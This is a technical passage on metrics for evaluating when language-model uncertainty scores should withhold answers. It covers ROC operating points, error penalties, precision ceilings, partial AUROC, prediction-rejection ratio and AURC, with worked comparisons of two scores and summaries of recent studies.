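A larger penalty for wrong answers thus moves the best operating point towards the low-FPR region, because the optimal slope grows in proportion to λ and ROC curves are usually steepest near their left edge. Base accuracy has just as strong an effect. At λ = 9, the optimal slope is 36 for a model with 20% base accuracy, 6 at 60%, and 1 at 90%. If base accuracy rose to 90% and the two ROC curves stayed the same, the best point for both scores would be at an FPR of 10%. Score A would then yield 540 − 9 × 10 = 450 points and Score B 495 − 9 × 10 = 405, so Score A would lead even though a wrong answer still cancelled out nine correct ones.

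### Precision targets

People often find it easier to say that 99% of the answers shown must be correct than to put a price on an error. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of a rejection is hard to define when errors and rejections come in different units. A precision target, *p*, can be turned into a limit on FPR by rearranging the formula for precision:

FPR ≤ TPR × π/(1 − π) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

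With a target of 99% and a TPR of 50%, the limit varies greatly with base accuracy:

| Base accuracy | Highest FPR allowed | Wrong answers allowed, per 1,000 questions | Precision if FPR is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.13% | 1 of 800 | 92.6% |
| 60% | 0.76% | 3 of 400 | 98.7% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 4 of 100 | 99.8% |

The right FPR depends on the model, which matters for any measure that fixes the FPR in advance. An FPR of 1% is much too lax for the weakest model here, since about one in fourteen of its answers would be wrong, and it is stricter than necessary for the strongest model.

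A precision target and a cost can also favour different scores, even when both seem to require 90% accuracy. The target applies to the average over all the answers given, so very reliable answers can make up for poor ones. Chow's rule at λ = 9 requires every accepted answer to have at least a 90% chance of being correct.

A 90% precision target favors Score A, which lets the system answer 400 questions, over Score B, which allows only about 354. At λ = 9, however, any set of answers that is exactly 90% correct earns zero points, because each wrong answer cancels out nine correct ones. Score B has 204 points after its first 244 answers and loses all of them over the next 110, of which only 71% are correct. The 90% average may be enough for someone who uses the answers in bulk, but it overstates the reliability of a single answer near the threshold.

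Franc and colleagues proved a general version of this. They showed that the same kind of strategy is optimal for minimizing total cost, for answering as many questions as possible within a limit on selective risk, and for minimizing selective risk while answering at least a given share of questions. The system accepts answers whose chance of error is below a cut-off, rejects those above it and, if necessary, accepts those exactly on it with a set probability. A good ranking therefore serves all three aims, and only the cut-off changes. Under a limit on selective risk, the cut-off is always at or above the limit. For Score B, a 10% limit gives a cut-off of 28.6%.

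Under the cost-based aim, whether to withhold an answer depends on that answer's own chance of being wrong, not on the accuracy of the answers accepted earlier. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) derives a matching result for the graph of errors against rejections, whose slope equals the rejection threshold. Withholding one more answer removes, on average, as much error as that answer's chance of being wrong.

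### The ceiling set by base accuracy

Some targets are out of reach whatever the score. At coverage *c* the system gives *cn* answers, and the model has produced only π*n* correct ones. The number of correct answers given cannot exceed either figure. Dividing by *cn* shows that

precision ≤ min(1, π/*c*).

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this standard bound as a first check on systems that diagnose rare diseases. Recalibrating the score or replacing it with a better one cannot raise the bound, because both only reorder answers the model has already produced. The remaining options they list are to use a more accurate model, give several candidate answers instead of one, or lower the target.

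At a base accuracy of 60%, precision cannot exceed 66.7% if the system answers 90% of questions, or 80% if it answers 75% of them. For a precision target *p*, coverage cannot exceed π/*p*, where π is the base accuracy. With a target of 99%, this model can answer at most 60.6% of questions, and a model with a base accuracy of 20% can answer at most 20.2%.

The ceiling also shows how much a better ranking could raise precision at the same coverage. At 77% coverage, Score A has a precision of 74.0% against a ceiling of 77.9%, so even a perfect ranking would add only 3.9 points. At 68% coverage, Score B has a precision of 70.6% against a ceiling of 88.2%, so a perfect ranking would add 17.6 points. A score may still miss a precision target that is below the ceiling. At 40% coverage, a perfect ranking would give no wrong answers, while Score A gives 40.

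### When only a few answers can be withheld

So far we have assumed that abstaining has no downside. This is false in many deployments, so some researchers focus on the opposite end of the curve. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, argue that abstaining on a large fraction of inputs is impractical. They had a classifier sort sentences in several languages into simple and complex, and withheld the most uncertain 1%, 5%, 10% or 15% of its predictions. Withholding 10% raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, from 0.81 to 0.85 on data similar to the training data. On text from other sources, the gains were smaller and sometimes negative.

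Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, compared three uncertainty scores on 14 combinations of model and benchmark, in which the model labeled images, or images with text, as safe or unsafe. They report results for coverage between 50% and 100%, and also between 90% and 100% for cases where "only a small abstention budget is available". Entropy gave the lowest average error in 11 of the 14 combinations over the wider range and in 9 over the narrower one. The spread of the model's scores across reworded prompts gave the lowest average error in 2 over the wider range and in 5 over the narrower one. The third score, the margin between the two labels, gave the lowest calibration error on accepted predictions in 10 of the 14 over the narrower range.

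A limit on abstention makes sense when people have to handle the answers the system withholds. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes situations where the cost of abstention can't be specified precisely, but the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the withheld inputs. Suppose a team can review 100 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example. Score A then has an FPR of 78% and Score B has one of 84%, both far from the low-FPR region. Of the 100 withheld answers, 87 are wrong with Score A and about 62 with Score B, so the team spends much more of its time reviewing correct answers if it uses Score B.

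The cost model can accommodate this by charging *r* points for each withheld answer. The system should then answer if

*q* > (λ − *r*)/(1 + λ),

and the optimal slope becomes

(λ − *r*)/(1 + *r*) × (1 − π)/π.

At λ = 9, a 4-point penalty for abstaining lowers the probability of being correct needed to justify answering from 90% to 50%, and lowers the slope from 6 to 0.67. These values are the same as at λ = 1 with no penalty for abstaining, so the best thresholds are the same too. The net loss is 2,150 points with Score A and 2,550 with Score B, compared with 3,000 for answering every question.

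Base accuracy determines whether the two ends of the curve conflict. To keep FPR at or below 1%, a system has to withhold at least 99% of the model's wrong answers. That is at least 39.6% of all questions at a base accuracy of 60%, 9.9% at 90%, and about 1% at 99%. A team that can review only 10% of questions cannot reach an FPR of 1% with the 60% model. With the 90% model it would need an almost perfect uncertainty score, and with the 99% model it could also withhold many correct answers. Khallaf and Sharoff's objection therefore applies most strongly to weak models, which are also the ones that most need to abstain.

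### Stating the penalty in the question

An evaluator can tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer, instead of applying a threshold from outside. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes and tests a proposal by Kalai and colleagues. They start from the observation that ordinary grading gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. They propose stating a threshold *t* in the prompt and scoring a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention *t*.

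Terven and colleagues use a different scale with a threshold τ, but the incentives are the same:

| Scoring | Correct | Wrong | Silence | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | 1 | −λ | 0 | λ/(1 + λ) |
| Terven and colleagues | 1 − τ | −τ | 0 | τ |
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | *t* | *t* |

Subtracting *t* from every score in the last row gives the row above it, with τ = *t*. Dividing that row by 1 − *t* gives the first row, with λ = *t*/(1 − *t*), so a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. The size of the difference between two methods does depend on the scale. At λ = 9, Score B gets 204 points and always abstaining gets 0. On the scale of Kalai and colleagues, they get 920.4 and 900.

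Models have so far followed such rules poorly. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' case study, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than always abstaining would have. Moon also ran 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 short questions. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than always abstaining would have.

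Moon's main finding is that the wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. On half of the questions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of questions, one model made decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could explain, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

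One possible explanation is that the models can't estimate how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by stating the probability in the prompt and asking the model whether to give the answer. The models still averaged only 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Poor estimates therefore cannot be the whole problem, at least in models of this size.

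Larger models respond more to thresholds and penalties, but still imperfectly. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Moon also reviews a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more questions as the stated penalty grew. The models made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

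If a model adjusted its abstentions to the stated penalty, each value of λ would produce a different point on the ROC plot, and the points would trace a curve. Without that adjustment, the points stay close together, much as they would for a model trained to abstain at a single rate.

An outside threshold avoids this problem because raising it can never increase coverage, but it still has to suit the questions being asked. Moon applied one to recalibrated P(True) scores. It clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at *t* = 0.5 when Moon recalibrated the scores using marked answers from the test questions themselves. But it did worse than the prompt at *t* = 0.75 when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and tested on another, PopQA.

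Terven and colleagues had the same difficulty with a selector, a copy of the model that they trained to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. On TriviaQA, the selector had average coverage of 30.9% and selective risk of 14.5%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for the recalibrated P(True) score. Their average score per question equals coverage × (precision − τ), so a system scores above zero, the score for always abstaining, only if its precision exceeds the threshold τ. On NQ-Open, the selector did better than P(True) but still scored below zero.

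## Measures that read only part of the curve

A system with a strict limit on errors operates at one threshold near the left edge of the ROC curve, so most of the curve matters little to its performance. Several measures therefore summarize only a single point or a section of the curve, though their names can be misleading about which part they cover.

### Measures at a single point

*TPR at a fixed FPR* is the height of the ROC curve at a chosen FPR. In the worked example, it is 5% for Score A and 40% for Score B at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR of 10%, it is 60% for Score A and 55% for Score B. Like FPR, it does not show how often the answers given are wrong.

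*Recall at a fixed precision* and *coverage at a fixed risk* set a target for the error rate among the answers the user sees. The evaluator finds the loosest threshold that meets the target, then reports the share of all correct answers that the system gives (recall) or the share of questions it answers (coverage). A precision of 98% is a risk of 2%, so these two targets give the same threshold. Score A never exceeds 90.0% precision, so the system can't answer any questions at this target. With Score B, it can answer the first 244 questions at 98.4% precision, and about three more if the curve is interpolated, which gives a recall of about 40%.

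A looser target moves the measured point well away from the strict end of the curve. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) reports the largest coverage that keeps risk at or below 20%, a limit described there as loose. Under that limit, the system gives 572 answers with Score A and 478 with Score B, and it lets through about a quarter of all wrong answers with either score. The measure also stops distinguishing between scores once base accuracy reaches 80%, because the system can then answer everything and stay within the limit.

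*FPR at 95% TPR*, often written FPR95, is the share of wrong answers the system gives at the threshold where it gives 95% of the correct ones. It measures the permissive end of the curve, though its name sounds strict.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | FPR at that point (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 5% | 40% | 1%, 1% |
| Coverage at 2% risk | 0% | 24.7% | none, 1.2% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 60% | 55% | 10%, 10% |
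| Coverage at 20% risk | 57.2% | 47.8% | 29%, 24% |
| FPR at 95% TPR (lower is better) | 50% | 87.5% | 50%, 87.5% |

Published values of FPR95 are often very high. In *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations from a model's internal activations, they range from 73% to 97% across eight methods, four models and two reasoning benchmarks. (Correct answers appear to be the positive class, since the AUPRC of near-random scores is low for weak models and high for strong ones.) A system using any of these thresholds would return most of the model's wrong answers. The figures can rank methods, but the thresholds are too permissive for anyone who needs to keep wrong answers out.

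Under the error-detection convention, FPR95 describes the other end of the curve. It is the share of correct answers withheld when the threshold is set to withhold 95% of the wrong ones. This share equals one minus the TPR at an FPR of 5% in the convention that treats correct answers as positives. It is 71% for Score A and 53% for Score B, so Score B is now better. The meaning of "TPR at 1% FPR" also changes. Under the error-detection convention, it is the share of wrong answers withheld when the system withholds at most 1% of the correct ones, which is 10% for Score A and 2.5% for Score B.

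Precision at a fixed recall has the same ambiguity. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), which proposes a hallucination detector, includes precision at 90% recall as a measure of "high-reliability deployment". If correct answers are the positive class, this is another permissive point, where 75% of the answers given are correct with Score A and 64% with Score B. If hallucinations are the positive class, as is common for detectors, the system withholds 90% of the wrong answers, so the FPR is 10%. But precision is then the share of withheld answers that are wrong, which is 60% with Score A and 57% with Score B.

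### Partial AUROC

A single point may be a poor guide to its neighbours, and with few wrong answers it is also noisy. *Partial AUROC* averages over a range instead. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to a chosen limit β:

partial AUROC = ∫₀^β TPR d(FPR).

The area up to an FPR of 10% is the sum of the first two trapezoids in the earlier AUROC calculation, which is 0.0295 for Score A and 0.0448 for Score B.

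Dividing by β gives the average TPR over the range, 29.5% for Score A and 44.8% for Score B.

The raw areas are hard to read because even a perfect score gets only β. McClish proposed a rescaling that the software package *pROC* offers as an option:

rescaled area = ½ × [1 + (partial area − min) / (max − min)].

Here min = β²/2 is the area under the chance diagonal over the same range, and max = β is the area under a perfect curve. A random score then gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, as with the full AUROC. For β = 0.10, min is 0.005 and max is 0.1, so Score A gets ½ × (1 + 0.0245/0.095) = 0.63 and Score B gets 0.71.

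| Upper limit on FPR | Raw area, A | Raw area, B | Rescaled, A | Rescaled, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0003 | 0.0020 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.0295 | 0.0448 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.3395 | 0.3148 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 100% (full AUROC) | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.765 |

Comparing two curves by partial area can give a different result from comparing them at the area's right-hand edge. At an FPR of exactly 10%, Score A gives more correct answers than Score B, but averaged over FPRs from 0 to 10%, it gives far fewer. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) recounts a related case from McClish, who compared two ROC curves for CT scans, one from readings made with the patient's clinical history and one from readings made without it. The curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but their partial areas from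 0 to 10% did not.

Critics of partial AUROC usually object that somebody has to choose β. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) calls the measure "somewhat unsatisfying" for this reason and examines average precision as an alternative. The choice matters because Score B has the larger area for any limit up to about 30%, and Score A has the larger area for any higher limit. But the full AUROC also involves a choice, β = 1, which gives an FPR of 90% as much weight as an FPR of 1%. An evaluator who knows the penalty for a wrong answer, or has a precision target, can derive a suitable limit from it. Sometimes an authority sets the limit. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* (Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that the World Health Organization requires community screening tests for tuberculosis to have a TPR above 90%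 and an FPR below 30%.

Even with a sensible limit, the average is weighted towards the higher FPRs in the range. With β at 10%, FPRs below 1% make up a tenth of the width and contribute less than 1% of Score A's area. If the system must operate at an FPR of 1%, the limit should be close to 1%.

Another objection is that a partial area loses some of the meaning of the full AUROC. The full AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs, the average TPR over all FPRs, and the average of one minus the FPR over all TPRs. Carrington and colleagues point out that the partial area keeps only the average TPR and treats positives and negatives differently.

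Chaibub Neto and colleagues answer part of this objection by giving the partial area as a joint probability. In the worked example with β = 0.10, it is the chance that a random wrong answer is among the 40 least uncertain wrong answers and that a random correct answer is less uncertain than that wrong answer. Dividing by 0.10 gives the chance that a random correct answer has lower uncertainty than a random one of those 40, which is 29.5% for Score A and 44.8% for Score B. The 40 wrong answers that are hardest to reject are a reasonable test for a system that must reject almost all wrong answers, although the set of 40 differs between the scores.

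Carrington and colleagues restore the symmetry with a *concordant partial AUC*, which is half the usual partial area plus half the area to the right of the same stretch of curve. For FPRs up to 10%, it is 0.300 for Score A and 0.292 for Score B, which reverses their order. Score A's curve reaches a TPR of 60% within this range and Score B's only 55%, so the area to the right is larger for Score A. The new measure therefore increases with the height a curve reaches at the limit, and it is less suited to comparing two scores in the low-FPR region. *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) notes that the limits must still be chosen by hand.

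### Two-way partial areas

A score can have a low FPR and still be useless if the system hardly answers anything. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, therefore set a minimum TPR as well as a maximum FPR. These limits define a rectangle at the top left of the ROC graph, and the *two-way partial AUC* is the area under the curve within that rectangle. With a minimum TPR of 10% and a maximum FPR of 1%, Score A has a two-way partial AUC of zero because its curve never enters the rectangle.

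Earlier work imposed the TPR floor indirectly, by measuring the ordinary partial area from the FPR at which each curve reached the required TPR up to the FPR cap. Yang and colleagues object that this area includes everything below the floor, and they show that including it can reverse the ranking of two curves.

Scores A and B show the same effect with a floor of 50% and a cap of 10%. Score A's curve reaches the floor at an FPR of 8.4% and Score B's at 7.0%. The indirect method gives 0.0090 to Score A and 0.0158 to Score B, mostly because it counts the area down to the axis and Score B's strip is nearly twice as wide. Score A is slightly ahead inside the rectangle, with an area of 0.00082 compared with 0.00075 for Score B.

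That lead depends on the floor. Lowering it to 30% gives Score B 0.0159 and Score A 0.0074. A two-way area suits a task with two real requirements, such as those in the tuberculosis guideline, but otherwise it adds a second number that has to be justified. The original method of computing it was also slow because it compared every positive with every negative. Chaibub Neto and colleagues compute it from the full AUROC and two one-way partial areas, which need only a sorted list.

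### The prediction-rejection ratio

The *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR) starts from the opposite end of the curve, where the system gives every answer. The system then withholds answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and after each step the evaluator records the average quality of the answers that remain. When each answer is graded as either correct or wrong, that average is precision, and the result is the accuracy-rejection curve mentioned earlier.

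Two baselines turn the area under this curve into a ratio. One is random rejection, which keeps average quality at 60% in the worked example, and the other is an oracle that rejects every wrong answer first. The formula is

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random).

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. PRR can usefully take graded quality scores as well as right-or-wrong labels. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes it from accuracy on multiple-choice and mathematics questions and from graded quality scores on translations and summaries.

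The name covers more than one formula. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes an original version by Malinin in which the random line falls steadily instead of staying flat. The line falls when the curve shows the remaining errors as a share of all questions, because random rejection removes errors at a steady rate. When answers are marked correct or wrong, this version equals 2 × AUROC − 1 (0.65 for Score A and 0.53 for Score B), so it adds no information to the AUROC. The flat-line version does, because precision is calculated over only the answers still given.

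Many papers stop the curve early. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* counts only the first 50% of rejections because rejecting more is "typically impractical". *ReDAct* (2026), which uses uncertainty to decide when an AI agent should hand over a decision, uses the same limit so that excessive rejection doesn't inflate the quality figures. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another to match each dataset's share of hallucinations.

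| Rejections counted | PRR, Score A | PRR, Score B | Lowest FPR reached (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0%, 0% |
| First 50% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 21%, 27% |
| First 10% | 0.78 | 0.38 | 78%, 84% |

The two scores have almost the same full PRR because Score B's advantage among the most confident answers offsets its weakness elsewhere. Truncation excludes that advantage. Reaching an FPR of 1% requires withholding 76% of answers with Score B and 97% with Score A, both far beyond the 50% limit. A truncated PRR suits a system that can withhold only a few answers, but for a model of this accuracy it does not measure performance in the low-FPR region. With a base accuracy of 90% and the same ROC curves, withholding 50% of answers would reduce the FPR to about 9% or 10%.

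### Logarithmic axes and the example of membership inference

An ordinary ROC plot gives the low-FPR region almost no room. If the horizontal axis is ten centimetres long, all FPRs below 1% fit into one millimetre. A *logarithmic* axis gives each factor of ten the same width, so on an axis from 0.1% to 100% the region below 1% fills a third of the plot. In the worked example, the smallest FPR above zero is one wrong answer in 400, or 0.25%. On a logarithmic axis that starts there, the curves for Scores A and B cross about 60% of the way along, compared with 9% on an ordinary axis. A logarithmic axis cannot show an FPR of zero, so the plot leaves out any correct answers ranked ahead of the first wrong one.

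Logarithmic ROC plots and TPR at a low FPR became standard in research on *membership inference*, a privacy attack in which the attacker guesses whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Members of the training set are the positive class, so a false positive is a non-member that the attacker labels as a member. Researchers used to judge attacks by their average accuracy or AUROC, but *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed the shortcomings of those measures.

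Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that classifies an example as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. On an image classifier the attack was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Only 48% of the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be members were members. Its accuracy came from identifying non-members, and it was right about all of the 1% it rated most likely to be non-members. They contrast this with a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at the rest. That attack would seriously breach those people's privacy, yet its AUROC would be only about 51%, lower than the simple attack's.

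Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting full ROC curves on logarithmic axes, with TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001% as an optional summary. They noted that other areas of computer security already did this. Later papers adopted both the curves and the summary. *SeqMIA* (2024) reports TPR at a low FPR and says the full logarithmic curve gives a more complete view than that single point. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses TPR at a low FPR and partial AUROC over the same region as its main measures, and full AUROC as a supplement.

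Abstention poses a similar problem when wrong answers have serious consequences, because a score can separate right answers from wrong ones well on average and still rank some wrong answers among the most certain. Evaluations of abstention have not adopted the same change in practice.

### What papers on language-model uncertainty report

AUROC is still usually the main measure reported. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses it because it is robust to class imbalance and needs no threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) report AUROC and AUPRC. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, lists six measures, none of them at a fixed low FPR: AUROC (the main one), F1, precision, recall, calibration error and speed.

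Researchers concerned with high-stakes errors may still choose a measure that covers the whole curve. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) study models that act through software tools, and they warn of irreversible errors such as transferring money or deleting data. They call AUROC the most appropriate measure and put their risk-coverage curves in an appendix. Readers can look up a strict operating point on those curves, but the comparison in the main results averages over every threshold.

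PRR is the main alternative. The software library *LM-Polygraph* (2023) used it to compare uncertainty scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), which extends that library, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also use PRR. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) adds it in an appendix to complement AUROC.

Some papers report performance at a threshold, but seldom a strict one. Seifi and colleagues report coverage at 20% risk and also how often a system is right to give or withhold an answer. For the second measure, they use the threshold that maximizes this accuracy on a small calibration set. This criterion treats giving a wrong answer and withholding a correct one as equally bad, which corresponds to λ = 1. In the worked example, the best thresholds at λ = 1 have FPRs of 50% for Score A and 10% for Score B.

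Papers less often report results at a fixed low FPR. In their survey of 159 papers, Liang and colleagues name five standard ranking measures, all areas or ratios of areas. They mention TPR at a low FPR only afterwards, among "other ranking metrics" that report a single point. Their counts are for families of measures, so they don't give the exact number of papers that use this one. Recent work that fixes a low FPR may treat errors as the positive class, as Chegini and colleagues do with their 1% limit.

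## Why summary areas rank the same scores differently

A summary area reduces a whole curve to one number. Areas differ in how heavily they count an error near the top of the ranked list, so they can disagree about which of two scores is better. On the worked example they do:

| Area | Random score | Perfect score | Score A | Score B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.827 | 0.765 | A |
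| AUPRC, correct answers positive | 0.6 | 1 | 0.852 | 0.857 | B, narrowly |
| AUPRC, wrong answers positive | 0.4 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.603 | A |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.094 | 0.192 | 0.194 | A, narrowly |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.122 | 0.136 | A |

At an FPR of 1%, the system gives eight times as many correct answers with Score B as with Score A. Yet Score B beats Score A on only one of the five summary areas, and by less than 0.01.

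### How AUROC and AUPRC weight errors

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two areas into the same form. Pick one correct answer and set the threshold at its uncertainty, so that the system gives this answer and everything ranked above it. Note the FPR and the coverage at that threshold, and repeat for every correct answer. Their Theorem 1, in the notation used here, is then

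AUROC = 1 − average of FPR,

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / coverage).

The second line follows from the formula for precision, which equals 1 − (1 − π) × FPR / coverage at any threshold. For a fixed set of answers π is constant, so the two areas differ only because AUPRC divides FPR by coverage. AUROC averages FPR evenly over the correct answers. In AUPRC, the same FPR lowers the area more when the system has given few answers.

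For score A, FPR rises from 1% to 50% between the first and third points, so the penalty under AUROC grows fifty-fold. Coverage also rises, from 3.4% to 77%, and the penalty under AUPRC increases only from 11.8% to 26.0%.

Theorem 2 concerns swapping a wrong answer with a correct one ranked directly below it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, because it changes the order of exactly one of the 240,000 pairs. According to the theorem, the swap raises AUPRC more when it is nearer the top. At ranks 1 and 2, it raises precision at the correct answer from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.0008 to average precision. At ranks 500 and 501 of Score A's list, it raises precision from 83.2% to 83.4% and adds about one three-hundredth as much.

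McDermott and colleagues state this theorem for every list, but it can fail when the answers at the top are mostly wrong. For example, a list might have five wrong answers, then nine correct ones, one wrong one and one correct one. Swapping the fifth and sixth answers raises precision at the first correct answer from 1/6 to 1/5, a gain of 0.033. Swapping the last two raises precision at the last correct answer from 10/16 to 10/15, a larger gain of 0.042. Scores that put mostly correct answers first rarely have this problem.

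### What one wrong answer adds to AURC and AUGRC

AURC averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. A wrong answer at rank *r* among *N* has no effect until the system has given *r* answers. From then on it adds 1/*t* to selective risk whenever the system has given *t* answers. Averaged over all *N* steps, its contribution is

(1/*N*) × (1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/*N*) ≈ ln(*N*/*r*)/*N*.

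AUGRC replaces selective risk with *generalized risk*, which divides the wrong answers given by all the questions instead of by the questions answered. The same wrong answer now adds 1/*N* at each of the last *N* − *r* + 1 steps, for a total of

(*N* − *r* + 1)/*N*².

With 1,000 answers, the contributions are:

| Rank of the wrong answer | Adds to AURC | Adds to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |
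| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

An error ranked first adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the list, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

Zhou and colleagues derive the logarithm for an unlimited population and the sum of fractions for a finite sample. They also show that the weights average one, so AURC is the ordinary error rate reweighted towards confident errors. An error therefore counts for more than average if it is among the most confident 37% of answers (a share of 1/*e*), and for less otherwise. Score A's four most confident errors are 1% of the model's 400 errors, but they make up about 9% of the score's AURC and 3% of its AUGRC.

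The area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the prediction-rejection ratio rank scores in the same order as AURC on the same set of answers, if the curve is not truncated. Liang and colleagues note that the first is one minus AURC, and they define the second as AURC rescaled between random and oracle rejection.

### Where the example's rankings reverse

Up to a recall of 40%, Score B's precision is 98.4% and Score A's is between 88% and 90%. This difference gives Score B an AUPRC advantage of 0.036. Score A does better at higher recall, which reduces that advantage to 0.006.

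The eightfold lead shrinks because precision depends on the number of wrong answers relative to a much larger number of correct ones. When the system gives 240 correct answers, it also gives 4 wrong ones with Score B and 27 with Score A. Score A produces nearly seven times as many errors, but its precision is only about 8 percentage points lower.

AURC behaves similarly. Relative to Score A, Score B gains 0.022 over the first 24.4% of coverage and loses 0.024 over the rest. AURC weights confident errors heavily, but Score A has only a few more of them than Score B, and the hundreds of errors at lower confidence outweigh that difference.

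Changing the positive class changes which end of the ranked list AUPRC emphasizes. When wrong answers are positive, the curve starts where the system withholds only its most uncertain answers. Of Score A's 230 most uncertain answers, 87% are wrong, compared with 62.5% of Score B's 320 most uncertain, so Score A has a clearly higher AUPRC. The low-FPR region is now at the high-recall end of the curve and has almost no influence on the area.

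*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls the two versions AUPR-Success and AUPR-Error. Many papers write only "AUPRC", and the class treated as positive may change within a single paper. *LoRU* (2026), on hallucination detection, treats wrong answers as positive for AUROC and correct answers as positive for AUPRC, though the choice affects only AUPRC.

Published results contain similar reversals. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained detectors to find the tokens at which a hallucination begins or continues, using the hidden states of the small model SmolLM2. Their positive class is the hallucinated token. Two of the detectors were a simple neural network that looks at one token at a time and BERT-CRF, which reads the whole sequence:

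| Task | Share of tokens | AUROC, simple network | AUROC, BERT-CRF | AUPRC, simple network | AUPRC, BERT-CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a hallucination | 2.4% | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.330 | 0.362 |
| Later tokens | 26.6% | 0.716 | 0.735 | 0.460 | 0.446 |

The areas disagree on both tasks, and in opposite directions. Neither area consistently favours the more elaborate detector. (Each figure comes from one training run, so gaps this small may be partly chance.)

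Two scores can also nearly tie on one area and differ widely on another. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tests nine detectors on models that answer questions about images of the gut. For the model Lingshu-32B, the highest token entropy in an answer had an AUROC of 74.7%, and the average token entropy had 74.6%. With hallucinations as the positive class, their AUPRCs were 62.0% and 74.8%. The answers ranked most uncertain must therefore contain a larger share of hallucinations when ranked by average entropy, which makes it the better choice for a team that can review only a few answers. The AUPRCs don't show which score keeps out more hallucinations at a strict threshold, because that depends on the answers ranked least uncertain.

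### The objection to AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC is unsuitable for comparing methods in general. Selective risk, they say, answers a question about one threshold: given that the system has accepted this prediction, how likely is it to be wrong? A benchmark that averages over thresholds should instead ask how often any prediction becomes a silent failure, meaning a wrong answer that the system gives. They set out five requirements for such an average:

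| Requirement | Meaning | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | It responds both to accuracy and to ranking quality | AUROC |
| Monotonicity | Improving either one, with the other fixed, improves the result | AUROC, AURC |
| Interpretable ranking | Ranking quality reflects how many swaps separate the list from a perfect one | AURC |
| Flexible scores | It accepts any confidence score | Measures that need probabilities |
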